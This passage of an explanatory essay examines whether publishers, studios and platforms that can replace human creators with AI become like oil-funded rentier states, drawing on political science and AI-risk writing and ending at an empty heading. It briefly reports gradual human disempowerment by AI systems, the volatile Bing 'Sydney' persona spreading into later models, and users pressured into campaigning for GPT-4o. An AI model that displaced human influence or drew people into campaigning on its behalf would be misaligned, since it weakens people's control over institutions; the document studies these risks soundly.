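# The Rentier-State Analogy for Cultural Institutions That No Longer Need Human Creators

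## Rentier states, the resource curse and the claim about culture

A rentier state lives largely on rents, such as oil revenue, rather than on taxing its citizens. Political scientists have long argued that the rulers of such states have less reason to heed the people they govern, because they do not need those people's money. The rentier-state analogy applies this argument to publishers, studios, news organisations and platforms (services, such as music streaming, that carry works to audiences and decide which ones to show). These businesses have relied on creators such as writers, musicians, actors and reporters for the work they publish. If AI systems can supply that work instead, managers may stop needing creators, and the analogy implies that they will then serve people less well, much as an oil-funded government does.

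Nobody has tested this claim as a whole. There is a large literature on oil states, a newer and more speculative one on AI, and scattered evidence about media firms. Most of it concerns a single step in the argument.

### Rent and the rentier state

Rent is the income from controlling a scarce resource that exceeds the cost of bringing it into use. Suppose a barrel of oil costs ten dollars to find, pump and ship, including an ordinary return for the investors, and sells for seventy. The other sixty dollars are rent. In *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, Beblawi (1987) drew on Adam Smith's view that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from high prices. Beblawi added that every economy contains some rent and that modern economists attach no blame to it, though a long tradition of hostility to unearned income still gives the word negative connotations. He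 reserved "rentier economy" for cases where rent predominates, and admitted that deciding when it does is a matter of judgement.

Early in the twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for European states that lent money to governments outside Europe. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, traces the current meaning to Hussein Mahdavy, who in a 1970 study of Iran defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Such rents include oil revenue, the fees Egypt collects from ships in the Suez Canal, and the money Jordan and Syria have earned from pipelines that cross their land. Foreign aid can count as well.

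Beblawi narrowed the definition with three further conditions. The rent must come from outside the country, it must go straight to the state, and only a few people may take part in producing it, while the majority spend it or pass it on.

The definition requires outside money because rent paid at home only moves income around. A landlord can live off tenants, but the tenants must first earn the rent, which takes a productive economy. Foreign oil buyers can support a whole country that lacks one. The condition that only a few people generate the rent excludes a country that lives on tourism, which also sells a gift of nature, because most of its people work for the income. Ross points out that farm exporters generally fall outside the definition too, because crops seldom yield rents, the proceeds mostly go to private hands, and farming employs many people. The Arab oil states of the 1980s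 met all three conditions. By Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90 per cent of their government revenue, while producing and distributing it employed no more than 2 to 3 per cent of the labour force.

Beblawi concluded from this that citizens who pay virtually no taxes are "far less demanding" about taking part in politics, and that the government's budget turns into a list of benefits to hand out. In Kuwait in the early 1950s, the ruler, Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim, had the state buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to market value. The purchases spread the oil money and gave those families a stake in the new state.

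The resource curse is the broader claim that resource wealth harms a country. Ross distinguishes three parts of it: slower growth, more civil war and less democracy. Malik (2017), in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, blames reliance on windfalls from abroad for much of the Middle East's unemployment and weak private sector, and for its limited political evolution. The analogy depends only on the political claim that resource wealth makes government less democratic and less accountable. Ross tested this claim on 113 states and proposed several mechanisms, including low taxes and patronage. Other scholars doubt that the curse exists.

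Much of the research on oil is about democracy, but film studios don't hold elections. Responsiveness, meaning how far an institution changes what it does when a given group's wishes change, could apply to both states and firms. Even an oil state can be responsive without being democratic. Gray, in *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*, argues that the Gulf monarchies have avoided democratisation but still have to respond to a core set of social needs, such as well-paid jobs for a fast-growing population. So a finding that oil wealth keeps autocrats in office would not, by itself, show how a media company will treat its writers or its readers.

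### How the idea reached writing on AI

The comparison between oil and AI owes much to Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. In *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*, Laine argued that AI able to replace labour would make people less important as a factor of production, which would weaken society's incentives to care about them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago named the effect and made the link to rentier states explicit. The two later developed the argument together in a series of essays.

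Drago argues that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten these institutions' hold on power. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Drago defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would remove the profit motive. To show why AGI resembles oil more than a tool, he imagines a company that employs junior analysts. Laptops made the analysts more productive, but the company still had to hire them because a laptop cannot carry out an instruction in plain English. An AI agent that does an analyst's work for $10,000 a year needs no analyst and saves the company at least 80 per cent. The company then has no reason to pay or train junior analysts.

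He also thinks one difference makes the AI case worse. Some petrostates have begun to build other industries because oil runs out or demand for it falls, and this gives them a reason to invest in their citizens. There would be no comparable pressure on anyone to move away from AI.

This argument covers firms as well as states, so it is the more direct source of the claim about culture. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) states its broadest form, that every industry could come to resemble mining, with owners of capital renting AI workers and needing no human ones. Taken literally, that includes record labels and newspapers. Most uses of the comparison, though, have been about governments. For example, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, invoke rentier states to argue for taxing the use of AI models, on the grounds that a government living off AI capital would lose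 its incentive to attend to citizens.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the other main source, argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. The paper applies the rentier comparison directly to states. A government funded by AI profits would depend less on its citizens' productivity and cooperation, as oil governments already do, and would lose less by rolling back their rights.

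Kulveit and colleagues use the word "rentier" only of states. In their chapter on culture, they argue from cultural evolution, the study of ideas, practices and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant has needed human hosts to remember it and pass it on. Useful variants, such as recipes or currency, often spread because they helped the communities that held them. Harmful ones could do only limited damage, because a community badly weakened by its own beliefs tended to lose out to its rivals, and the beliefs disappeared with it. They worry that AI systems which create, select and transmit cultural material will loosen these limits, so that an idea could spread widely even if the people exposed to it fared badly. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists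 wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models, some of which adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. They concede that the actual harm was small.

In this argument, a host is anyone who repeats an idea, so a listener who hums a tune counts as much as its composer. The argument does not involve a payer, an employer or a threat to stop work. The process could happen while every musician still had work, if AI systems did most of the selecting and spreading. A streaming service could also drop all its musicians without starting the process, as long as human listeners still chose what to hear and share.

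The rentier analogy for cultural institutions therefore extends what Kulveit and colleagues wrote, though there is some support for it in their paper. They hold that reliance on human labour keeps large systems in line with human interests, and in their chapter on the economy they expect unions to lose leverage once employers have AI alternatives. (Leverage here means what a group can make an institution concede by threatening to withdraw its work, money or attention.) But they do not combine these points into a claim that a publisher or a platform becomes a kind of rentier.

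### The extension, premise by premise

Set out in full, the extended argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Institutions serve those they depend on.
2. Cultural institutions have depended on human creators.
3. AI removes that dependence.
4. So cultural institutions will serve people less.

Nearly all the research on the resource curse bears only on Premise 1, the lesson that its defenders take from oil states. Premise 2 is about history, and it is easy to overstate. A record label has always needed musicians but has seldom needed any particular one, and creators as a group may have had much more leverage than most of them had individually. Premise 3 is a forecast, and it is a matter of degree. It comes true for a company that becomes creator-independent, meaning that the company could lose its human creators without losing much revenue. A company can publish a great deal of AI-made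 work without being creator-independent if its customers mainly pay for the human-made work.

The larger problem is that premises 2 and 3 are about creators, while the conclusion is about people in general. The premises strictly imply only that cultural institutions will serve creators less. To extend this to everyone else, the argument needs another premise, either that creators' leverage used to protect audiences too or that audiences are losing leverage of their own.

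Creators, audiences and funders have distinct roles. A creator supplies the work. An audience reads, watches, listens or plays, and gives money or attention in return. A funder supplies the money. One person may hold several of these roles. A newspaper subscriber is both audience and funder, and someone who posts videos and watches other people's is both creator and audience. At a free radio station, the audience and the funder are separate, because advertisers pay for the listeners' attention. At an opera house that depends on donations, the funders may be a few wealthy families.

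In a state that lives on taxes, citizens do the work, pay taxes out of their wages and receive services. Oil money lets the government do without both their work and their taxes, so the theory of the rentier state never had to distinguish the two. Applying the theory to a media company requires that distinction. A streaming service that replaces its musicians with a music generator owes fewer royalties, but its revenue still comes from subscribers and advertisers. Beblawi's condition about production carries over well, since only a few people would be producing the catalogue. His condition about outside money does not, because the company still earns its income from the people it is supposed to serve, or from advertisers who want to reach them.

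AI-made work may not bring in rent. If anyone can generate a passable song for next to nothing, songs are no longer scarce, and controlling a large number of them is worth little. Access to listeners is still scarce, and a platform that controls it may well collect rent, but it could also do so with songs by human musicians.

Drago expects companies to depend on people as consumers only for a short time, because people who have lost their jobs will have little to spend. On this account, audiences lose their leverage because wages collapse across the whole economy, regardless of what happens to novelists and session musicians. Kulveit and colleagues treat the replacement of humans in producing culture and in consuming it as two strands of one transition, which suggests another way audiences could lose leverage. If AI systems came to make up much of the audience, a company might no longer need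 human attention either. Both claims concern a world far more automated than one in which a publisher has merely stopped commissioning authors.

People take three positions on the analogy, depending on which of these premises they accept. Those who expect institutions to neglect the creators they do not need accept premises 1 to 3, which are enough to support their conclusion about creators. To extend that conclusion to audiences, they must also show that creators had been defending something audiences wanted, as when a reporter refuses to drop a story that an advertiser dislikes.

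Others hold that audiences keep culture responsive. They accept premise 1, that institutions serve those they depend on, and can grant that AI will replace many creators. They reject premise 2 because they think the dependence that matters is on audiences rather than creators. On this view, publishers needed authors only because readers wanted books, so a publisher with no authors still has to please readers if they still pay and can still go elsewhere.

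Critics of the resource curse dispute premise 1. If oil wealth only weakly affects how governments treat citizens, or does so only where institutions were already poor, then dependence is not the general law that the argument requires. These critics can accept that cultural institutions relied on creators and that AI will end that reliance, and still see no reason to predict from the record of oil states that a publisher or a platform will serve anyone worse.

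## The case that institutions neglect creators they do not need

The analogy is most convincing when applied to creators alone. A publisher that can fill its list without novelists has less reason to give novelists what they ask for, and this can be true even if readers are happy. How strongly the research on oil states supports the prediction depends on how oil is supposed to make rulers less accountable. Ross sorts the explanations into three groups. In the "rentier effect", a government uses oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and stop independent groups from forming. In the "repression effect", it spends on soldiers and police. In the "modernization effect", a country grows rich without its people moving into the skilled jobs that usually come with wealth. Ross thinks several of these can operate in one country at once.

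### Bargaining for work

In early modern England and France, monarchs who tried to raise taxes faced demands for representation in return. A government funded by oil does not have to make this exchange. The example closest to culture is the merchants of Kuwait and Qatar. Jill Crystal, whose work Ross draws on, found that the discovery of oil made both governments less accountable to the traditional merchant class.

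For a cultural institution, the work itself is the counterpart of the tax. A studio that needs a script has to negotiate with a writer, who can ask not only for a fee but also for a credit, a share of later sales, or a say over changes. If the studio can generate a usable script, that negotiation never takes place. The match is close because ruler and studio both used to make concessions to get something they needed.

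Only half of the taxation argument carries over to cultural institutions. In that argument, citizens who pay no tax are supposed to ask for less, and a government that doesn't need their tax can ignore what they do ask for. The second half applies to creators, but the first doesn't, because a citizen excused from tax is better off, whereas a writer who gets no commissions is worse off and will probably complain more. So the analogy predicts loud complaints with little effect, unlike the political quiet of a rich Gulf state.

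In Canada, Meta refused to bargain for work that it thought it could do without. A 2023 law required it to pay publishers for news shared on Facebook and Instagram, so it blocked news on both. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found in a preliminary 2024 report, *When journalism is turned off*, that Canadian outlets' engagement on Facebook fell sharply while users' behaviour did not change substantially. Members of political groups posted screenshots of articles instead of links, and total engagement with news in those groups held steady. Users evidently still wanted the news, and Meta was still carrying some of it without paying anyone. *Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Chris Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that after a year the outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement on the two platforms and had not made it up on other social media.

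Meta did not replace the news with AI-made work, so the episode is evidence only about the premise that institutions serve those they depend on. The episode is also not over. The block was still in place in November 2026, though *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook’s news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026) reported preliminary talks, and Meta sounded optimistic in MobileSyrup's *Meta says news 'very likely' to return to its platforms in Canada* (2026).

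### How much creators can demand

A calculation with invented numbers shows what creators' leverage depends on. Suppose a platform earns *R* a year with human work. If it replaced all of that work with AI-made work, it would lose a share *d* of its revenue, because some of its audience would leave or pay less, and it would pay *k* for the replacement. Let *w* stand for everything the platform concedes to creators, including fees, royalties and the cost of any conditions it accepts. It keeps *R* − *w* if it stays with human creators and (1 − *d*)*R* − *k* if it replaces them. Staying is worthwhile as long as

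*R* − *w* ≥ (1 − *d*)*R* − *k*, which simplifies to *w* ≤ *dR* + *k*.

The most the platform will concede to all its creators together is therefore *dR* + *k*. With *R* = 100, *d* = 0.6 and *k* = 5, the limit is 65, at which point the platform keeps 35 whichever it chooses. If AI-made work improves until *d* is 0.1 and *k* is 1, the limit falls to 11. Changing one number at a time shows where the fall comes from:

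| Revenue lost by replacing creators | Limit if replacement costs 5 | Limit if replacement costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 65 | 61 |
| 10 per cent | 15 | 11 |

Cheaper AI alone lowers the limit by only 4, while an audience that no longer minds the difference between human and AI work lowers it by 50. Creators' leverage over the platform therefore depends mostly on the audience's preference for human work. Even if a song generator were free, musicians would still have considerable leverage if most listeners refused to listen to its songs.

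Creators may get much less than the limit. Before any substitute existed, *d* was close to 1 and the limit was close to the platform's entire revenue, yet creators rarely received anything near that much. One reason is that the limit applies to creators acting together. Suppose the platform in the example has 1,000 creators, and losing any one would cost it 0.005, because most of that person's listeners would switch to someone else. Bargaining separately, the creators could get at most 5 in total, compared with 65 if they all threatened to leave at once. A star whose fans would leave too can get more, but there are few such stars.

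The Australian rock band King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard left Spotify in July 2025 in protest at its chief executive's investment in AI-powered military software. *King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard Respond to AI Clone on Spotify* (Moderelli, 2025) lists Massive Attack and Godspeed You! Black Emperor among the other acts that have done the same. An act called King Lizard Wizard then appeared on Spotify with AI-generated songs that reused the band's titles and lyrics. Complete Music Update's *After King Gizzard boycotted Spotify, tracks by an AI clone* reports that the songs apparently stayed up for several weeks. They were crude, and there is no evidence that they kept any of the band's fans on Spotify. Still, a stranger could put substitutes for the band's missing songs on the service at almost no cost and with no effort from Spotify.

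Google has come close to measuring *d* for one kind of work. From November 2024 to January 2025 it hid 13,409 European news domains from 1 per cent of its users in eight EU countries. *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025), by the company's director of economics, reported no measurable effect on advertising revenue. Liu's longer *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (2025) found that daily users of Search fell by 0.77 per cent and total ad revenue by 0.03 per cent. The margin of error allows for a revenue loss of about half a per cent, so on revenue of 100, all these publishers together could have held out for about 0.5 at most. They mattered more to Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, which lost 5.5 per cent of its users and 2 per cent of its revenue. Discover was still losing users when the experiment ended.

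Google ran the experiment to guide its negotiations over payments to publishers, so it had an interest in a low figure. However, the assessment firm Coalfire later confirmed that Google had carried out the test and the calculations accurately. Google also removed the news without putting anything comparable in its place. If AI-written news is better than none, replacing the publishers would cost Google even less than removing them did. A newspaper that dropped its reporters would be unlikely to see the same result, because people also use a search engine for things other than news, such as finding florists and booking flights.

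### Patronage

Oil money also pays for patronage. According to studies Ross cites, Saudi Arabia's spending programmes reduced the pressure for democracy, and Mexico's oil boom of the 1970s helped prop up one-party rule. The closest equivalents in culture are creator funds, through which platforms pay their users bonuses for posting, and grant schemes for publishers. Google puts its financial support for news organisations in the billions, counting shared advertising revenue and the training and funding it offers through the Google News Initiative. A newspaper that receives such money might go easier on the donor, and creator funds might keep creators quiet, but both ideas are conjecture.

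A generous payment can also reflect the recipients' bargaining power. Drago and Laine point out that Silicon Valley companies have done their engineers' laundry because they badly needed the engineers and feared losing them to competitors. A platform's bonus looks more like patronage when the platform alone decides the amount and could stop paying without losing the work.

But a platform has no obvious reason to pay for the goodwill of people it doesn't need. Oil states differ enormously in whether they do this. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, Oman cut deaths of young children from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial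 Guinea cut them only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend according to the threats they see to their own survival.

By the same reasoning, a platform would pay creators while they could still hurt it, perhaps by lobbying legislators or embarrassing it in front of customers, and would stop once they couldn't. Google's dealings with European publishers are consistent with this. Liu reports that Google has licensing agreements with more than 4,400 publications in 24 EU countries, even though he estimated from an experiment that their work was worth about nothing to the company. Google set up the programme to comply with EU copyright law, so a legislature can sometimes give leverage to creators who have none of their own.

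### Groups that never form

Democratic demands usually come from groups independent of the state, such as a merchant middle class or civic associations. Several scholars have argued that oil states keep such groups from forming, but they disagree about whether rulers do it on purpose. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent civil institutions. Ruth First saw no consistent policy against a local middle class in Libya, but thought the state's own business ventures left that class little room to grow.

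First's version applies more easily to culture. A company that stops taking on junior staff has no need to fight a union, because the people who would have joined it are never hired. Drago and Laine expect most firms to adopt AI by leaving entry-level posts unfilled rather than by sacking people. Hollywood's writers and actors could strike in 2023 because their unions already existed, but a trade in which most newcomers never find regular work may never form a union. Music scenes could suffer too. Musicians, small venues and local labels depend on one another, and if beginners can no longer earn a little from advertising jingles or session work, fewer of them will stay long enough to form a scene. This is an inference from how such groups start, and nobody has yet documented it as an effect of AI.

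Competition law makes joint bargaining harder for the creators who remain, because freelancers who agree on a price can look like a cartel. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue that journalists, researchers and artists need organisations to negotiate with AI companies for them, and they ask competition authorities to make clear that such joint ventures do not break antitrust law. In the example of the thousand creators, the right to bargain jointly is worth the difference between 5 and 65. The law restricted joint bargaining well before AI, so it does not show that AI prevents groups from forming, but it does make existing unions harder to replace once they are lost.

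### Demotion and removal

According to the repression account, people in oil states may want democracy as much as anyone, but their governments have the money to repress them. A platform cannot jail a musician, but it can show a creator's work to fewer people or remove it. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compares how much 40 news organisations posted with how much users reacted. Reactions fell after Facebook changed its ranking system to give news less prominence, even though the organisations were posting more. Pages unrelated to news saw no such fall, so it is unlikely that people were just losing interest in Facebook. A creator who depends on a feed to reach an audience also depends on it to tell that audience about a dispute with the platform.

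Even so, this is the weakest of the parallels. The governments Ross describes use force to suppress political demands, while a platform may demote news because it expects people to spend longer on something else. Facebook did so without needing AI-made work to replace it, and a demoted newspaper can still publish elsewhere. Removal can even help creators. In MusicRadar's *Seriously wtf*, Spotify said that it had removed King Lizard Wizard for violating its ban on impersonation and had paid no royalties on the streams. Meta's block in Canada is closer to retaliation because it was a response to a demand for payment, although that demand came from Parliament.

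AI could make the parallel closer in two ways. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, and that people can refuse orders. Far fewer people need to cooperate to change a ranking system, and automation could reduce the number further. A platform with plenty of AI-made work can also replace whatever it demotes, so it loses less by demoting it.

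### Fewer people trained in a craft

Ross bases the modernization effect, which works independently of the government, on Ronald Inglehart's argument that education makes people better at organising and specialised jobs give them bargaining power against elites. An oil economy can grow without creating many of those jobs. Ross suggests that a government may meanwhile pay generously for schools, leaving its citizens well educated but still politically weak. Similarly, a country could have full art schools and hardly any paid work for illustrators.

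A craft could decline without any publisher intending it. When people expect a task to be automated, workers stop learning it and firms stop teaching it, sometimes before machines can do it well. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Drago and Laine note that entry-level employees learn enough to do harder tasks by doing simple, thankless ones. A magazine that gives its fact-checking to an AI system may therefore have nobody to promote to editor in ten years.

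This parallel is fairly close, but scarcity can also help the creators who remain. If audiences still want film scores orchestrated by people, and few people know how to orchestrate them, those few can charge more. The loss of training weakens creators as a group mainly if audiences stop caring whether a person made the work at about the same time. That might happen, since people who grow up with mostly AI-made music may not miss human-made music they have seldom heard, but this is speculation.

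### What plays the part of oil

Ross's argument applies to minerals such as copper but not to crops such as coffee, because mining, like oil production and unlike farming, tends to yield rents and employs few people. His regressions linked mineral exports, but not farm exports, to less democratic government. A catalogue made by people needs many workers, as a plantation does, while one made by AI needs few, as a mine does. The comparison slightly overstates how much an institution needs any one creator, because even a farm that needs many labourers can usually replace any one of them easily.

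The resource that would supply a cultural institution's rents is harder to identify. Computing power is scarce and expensive, and Drago and Laine expect data centres, energy and land to keep their value when human labour loses it. But most publishers would lease computing power from someone else, so any rents would go to the owners of the chips and data centres, leaving the publisher in the position of a country that imports its oil.

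Drago and Laine call AI labs "the new rentiers" because every business that replaced its workers would be paying the labs. How much a lab could charge a publisher depends on competition. Suppose the platform with revenue of 100 and *d* of 0.1 currently concedes 30 to its creators. A lab with the only good generator could charge the platform nearly 20 and still leave replacement worthwhile, so the lab would get most of what the creators lost. If several labs offered equally good generators, the price would fall towards the cost of running them. Vincent and colleagues mention that labs try to train on the output of their rivals' leading models, which makes such a monopoly difficult to keep.

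The archive of past human work is the best candidate for the source of rent. People built it over generations, and using it now takes little labour. *Dream machine* (2026) describes an "extractive" creative economy in which a few platform companies absorb the work of millions of authors into their models without consent or payment. The companies then sell access, at a fraction of the old price, to the studios and agencies that used to hire those authors. Vincent and colleagues explain why authors receive so little of the money. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero unless something restricts access, and the gains go to whoever can gather and process it at scale. Copyright is one such restriction, but AI weakens it by making it easier to extract the parts of a work that copyright does not protect.

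A record label or film studio with a large back catalogue therefore comes closest to an oil state, because it owns the catalogue and needs few people to exploit it. A platform that only hosts other people's work has no such catalogue, which may be why publishers are nervous about terms of service. *Canadian news publishers worried about Meta's new terms of service* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported in October 2026 on fears that new terms would let Meta scrape publishers' websites to train AI. Meta revised the wording and said that the terms did not change how it uses web crawlers. Murray lists AI licensing among the possible routes to a deal in Canada, so an archive may give publishers something to sell to a company that has gone without their links for three years.

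Training on a song doesn't use it up the way burning uses up oil, but an archive of human work does go out of date. *The Relic Condition* (2026), which is about universities, describes a loop in which AI captures scholars' reasoning, institutions use it to replace the scholars, and the incentive to produce new scholarship weakens until the AI has little new material to draw on. Vincent and colleagues fear something similar for information in general. If they are right, Drago is too quick to say that AI, unlike oil, cannot run out. Institutions would need new human work again, and creators would recover some leverage if enough of them still had the skills. The shortage would affect a news service within days, but a supplier of background music for cafés might not notice it for decades.

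### Whether there was much to lose

Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters, arguing that cultural institutions never served creators or the public well and so have little responsiveness to lose. Labels have tied musicians to bad contracts for as long as labels have existed, and many media companies put attention ahead of accuracy long before AI.

Kulveit and colleagues are vulnerable to this objection because they start from the claim that today's economies, states and cultures are "fairly aligned" with what people want. In a footnote they make a weaker claim, that some mechanisms now maintain some degree of alignment and that AI threatens them. The analogy needs only the weaker claim, because it predicts that institutions will treat creators worse, whether or not they treated them well before.

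Whether creators end up worse off depends on how much they had been getting. In the earlier example, the limit on what they could demand fell from 65 to 11. Creators who had been getting 30 must give up at least 19 or be replaced. Creators who had been getting 8 are already under the new limit, and the platform still does better by keeping them. So the objection is partly right. Creators who had bargained well, such as unionised screenwriters and staff reporters on good contracts, have the most to lose, while a musician who gets a few dollars a month from streaming has little left to lose. But if creators got the 8 by bargaining, and they go on getting the same fraction of the limit, it would drop to less than 1.5.

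Whether AI leaves the public worse off depends a lot on the date used for comparison. Vincent and colleagues describe the information economy of the late twentieth century as flawed but provisionally stable, with functioning artistic and journalistic professions. They date the first signs of trouble to around 2010, when file sharing and social media reduced the incentive to invest in art and journalism. Facebook's demotion of news and Meta's withdrawal of it in Canada came later, and in neither case had the company first found an AI replacement for reporters. Both cases fit the premise that institutions neglect people they can do without. They also show that much of this neglect had already happened, so the fair baseline for judging AI is the strained media business of the past decade.

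## The case that audiences, not creators, keep culture responsive

Creators could lose most of their leverage without audiences being any worse off. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), notes he calls very rough, the AI researcher Tom Davidson replies to Kulveit and colleagues. He grants that AI systems will probably dominate the supply of culture, but argues that humans will dominate demand as long as they have much more money than AIs do, and that producers have to make what buyers want.

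Davidson admits that AI may exploit people's psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. But he expects others, including later generations, to see that people who fall for such material do badly, losing status and money, and to copy those who do well by choosing culture that helps them flourish. He does not consider this argument conclusive, and he sets aside the possibility that the AI systems themselves are misaligned.

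Audiences can also organise. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for counting only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them and may mobilise against it. U.S. Catholic describes a case in which readers did something like this. Almost as soon as the publisher Hachette released a book, readers complained that parts of it seemed AI-generated. An expert then checked the text, and Hachette withdrew the book and cancelled its American publication. The readers caught what the publisher had missed, though nobody knows how many such books readers also miss. People in the industry told the *New York Times* that there had been many close calls.

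### Who stands in for the citizen

Anyone who compares a media company with an oil state has to decide who corresponds to the citizens, and the conclusion depends on that choice.

Creators can be seen as the taxpayers in this analogy, with their work as the tax. AI could well let a company do without them. But a film studio doesn't exist to serve its screenwriters in the way a government exists to serve its taxpayers. When a car maker automates its assembly line and stops needing welders, nobody concludes that its cars will get worse. U.S. Catholic cites research from Stanford's business school on a large website that sells digital images. Once AI images entered the market, the number of images for sale soared, the number made by humans fell dramatically, and customers seemed to prefer the AI ones. The site apparently served its buyers well even though human artists contributed far less.

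Losing creators could make a company more responsive to its audience, because creators have tastes of their own. *When or What* (2025) compares the subjects speakers choose for online talks with those viewers watch. Talks about minorities made up a small share of the videos but drew high average views. A company that generated its own talks could make more of them without waiting for speakers to take an interest.

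If audiences are the taxpayers in the analogy, a company would be independent of them if its income continued whatever they did, as it might with a large endowment or a billionaire owner willing to cover its losses. A music generator cuts costs but provides no such income, so a subscription service with no musicians still depends on its subscribers and is not a rentier.

A service that no longer needs human creators may have more reason to please its subscribers. For example, with invented numbers, a music service might earn 100 from subscriptions, pay musicians 60 per cent of its revenue and spend 30 on everything else, leaving a profit of 10. If a fifth of its subscribers left, revenue would fall by 20 and royalties by 12, so profit would fall by 8. If the service replaced the musicians with a generator at a fixed cost of 5, and no subscribers minded, profit would rise to 65, but losing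 a fifth of the subscribers would then reduce profit by the full 20.

The same numbers also partly support the comparison with an oil state. With musicians, the service starts to lose money once a quarter of its subscribers have left, whereas with the generator it can lose 65 per cent of them and still break even. An owner who cares only about profit will try harder to keep subscribers, but one who also wants political influence, or wants to avoid trouble, can annoy many of them without the service losing money. Competition might shrink this margin by forcing the service to cut its prices.

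OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that audiences can have leverage over a product that has no human authors. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described the episode in an interview with 80,000 Hours. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users had formed intense relationships with the older model that the company could not ignore their outcry and backed down at the time. Duvenaud agrees that these users got what they wanted. He is more worried about why they wanted it, since nobody had intended to make people campaign for an AI model.

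A free service funded by advertising resembles the oil state more closely. Its audience is like citizens who pay no tax, and its advertising income is like oil revenue from abroad. Such a service doesn't need its audience to pay, and commercial radio achieved this about a century ago without AI. But foreign oil buyers don't care whether the exporting country's citizens are content, whereas advertisers won't pay for a programme that nobody hears, so listeners can still punish a station by switching off.

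Such a station would still depend on its listeners unless AI replaced them too. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put Davidson's argument to him, Duvenaud accepted that people with money will always support a niche of culture made for them. He expects that niche to be very small compared with a larger, faster economy in which machines mostly make culture for other machines, and he fears it could easily be crushed. A publisher that sold to machines would not need human readers, but it would not gain machine customers by dismissing its authors.

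### What creators did that audiences cannot

Audiences can judge only what reaches them. Subscribers can cancel over a bad article, but they never hear about a good one that an editor killed to please an advertiser. The reporter who wrote it knows it was killed, and she can object at the editorial meeting, refuse to write something more flattering, or leak the story to a rival.

A publisher that generates its articles has fewer people who can refuse a request or leak. Its AI system may refuse some requests, but the system's developer decides which ones, and the publisher can switch to a supplier whose system refuses less. The remaining editors and engineers can still leak, but possibly none of them has spent weeks on the story. If reporters used to protect readers in this way, readers could lose that protection and still pay as much as before.

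Creators' scruples protect audiences mainly when their jobs are secure enough for them to refuse work, and many freelancers cannot afford to turn down a commission. Duvenaud's own example of culture that serves people badly is clickbait, which human creators have been producing for years. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and its makers know what they are doing, but anyone who makes long educational videos instead gets fewer views.

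Creators also offer work that nobody has ordered. Bertram (2026), in *A note on the threat to art from AI*, recalls Marx's view that Milton produced *Paradise Lost* as a silkworm produces silk, because it was in his nature. Marx contrasted him with the hack who writes books to a publisher's instructions. Readers could hardly have demanded the poem before it existed, though they could admire it afterwards.

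*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) formalizes this difference in a model. Each person on a platform has a taste, represented by a point *x* in a space of possible content. A creator who works by hand incurs a cost *c* and produces a work of exactly type *x*. A creator who uses AI incurs no cost and gets a random draw from a fixed distribution *g*, which is the same for everyone. If creators stop working by hand, the works on offer follow *g* rather than their makers' tastes. Suppose 10 of a platform's 1,000 creators love sea shanties, but only one in every 1,000 works drawn from *g* is a shanty. The platform would get ten shanties if everyone worked by hand and about one if everyone used AI.

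The model understates what AI can supply, since anyone can ask a generator for a shanty. It is harder to ask for a kind of work that nobody has thought of yet. But generating works is free, so the platform could generate 10,000 and get its ten shanties that way, though it would then have to show them to someone.

Whether a platform offers variety depends on its incentives, and audiences may not be able to supply the right ones. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it* (2026) models a consumer who learns her own tastes by trying what a provider chooses to offer. If the offerings are too alike, she learns little from each one and may never discover what she would have enjoyed. The paper mentions Netflix, which controls recommendation, distribution and, increasingly, production. A subscriber's contentment with such a service is therefore weak evidence that she is missing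 nothing. The paper also studies ways of offering variety without knowing what people prefer, so a platform could in principle surprise its audience without any human authors.

So far AI seems to make culture more uniform. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research in which access to generative AI improved individuals' creative work but made the work as a whole less diverse. The paper also cites evidence that recommender systems narrow what people choose without making them more satisfied. Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, likens the output of generative AI to Muzak. This suggests that variety will not appear by itself, though it doesn't show what a platform could achieve if it tried to be adventurous.

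Scarcity used to give creators another kind of freedom. A commenter on Davidson's post observes that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostile opinions, because no writer friendly to the aristocracy was nearly as witty. The commenter is reassured that if AI makes wit abundant, every side can produce equally engaging work, and material that favours humans will win if humans prefer it. But abundant wit would have let the court enjoy a flatterer and ignore Voltaire. An audience that can get any opinion equally well written never has to put up with one it dislikes. That would make culture more responsive to audiences, but not obviously better.

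### Where audiences get their money and tastes

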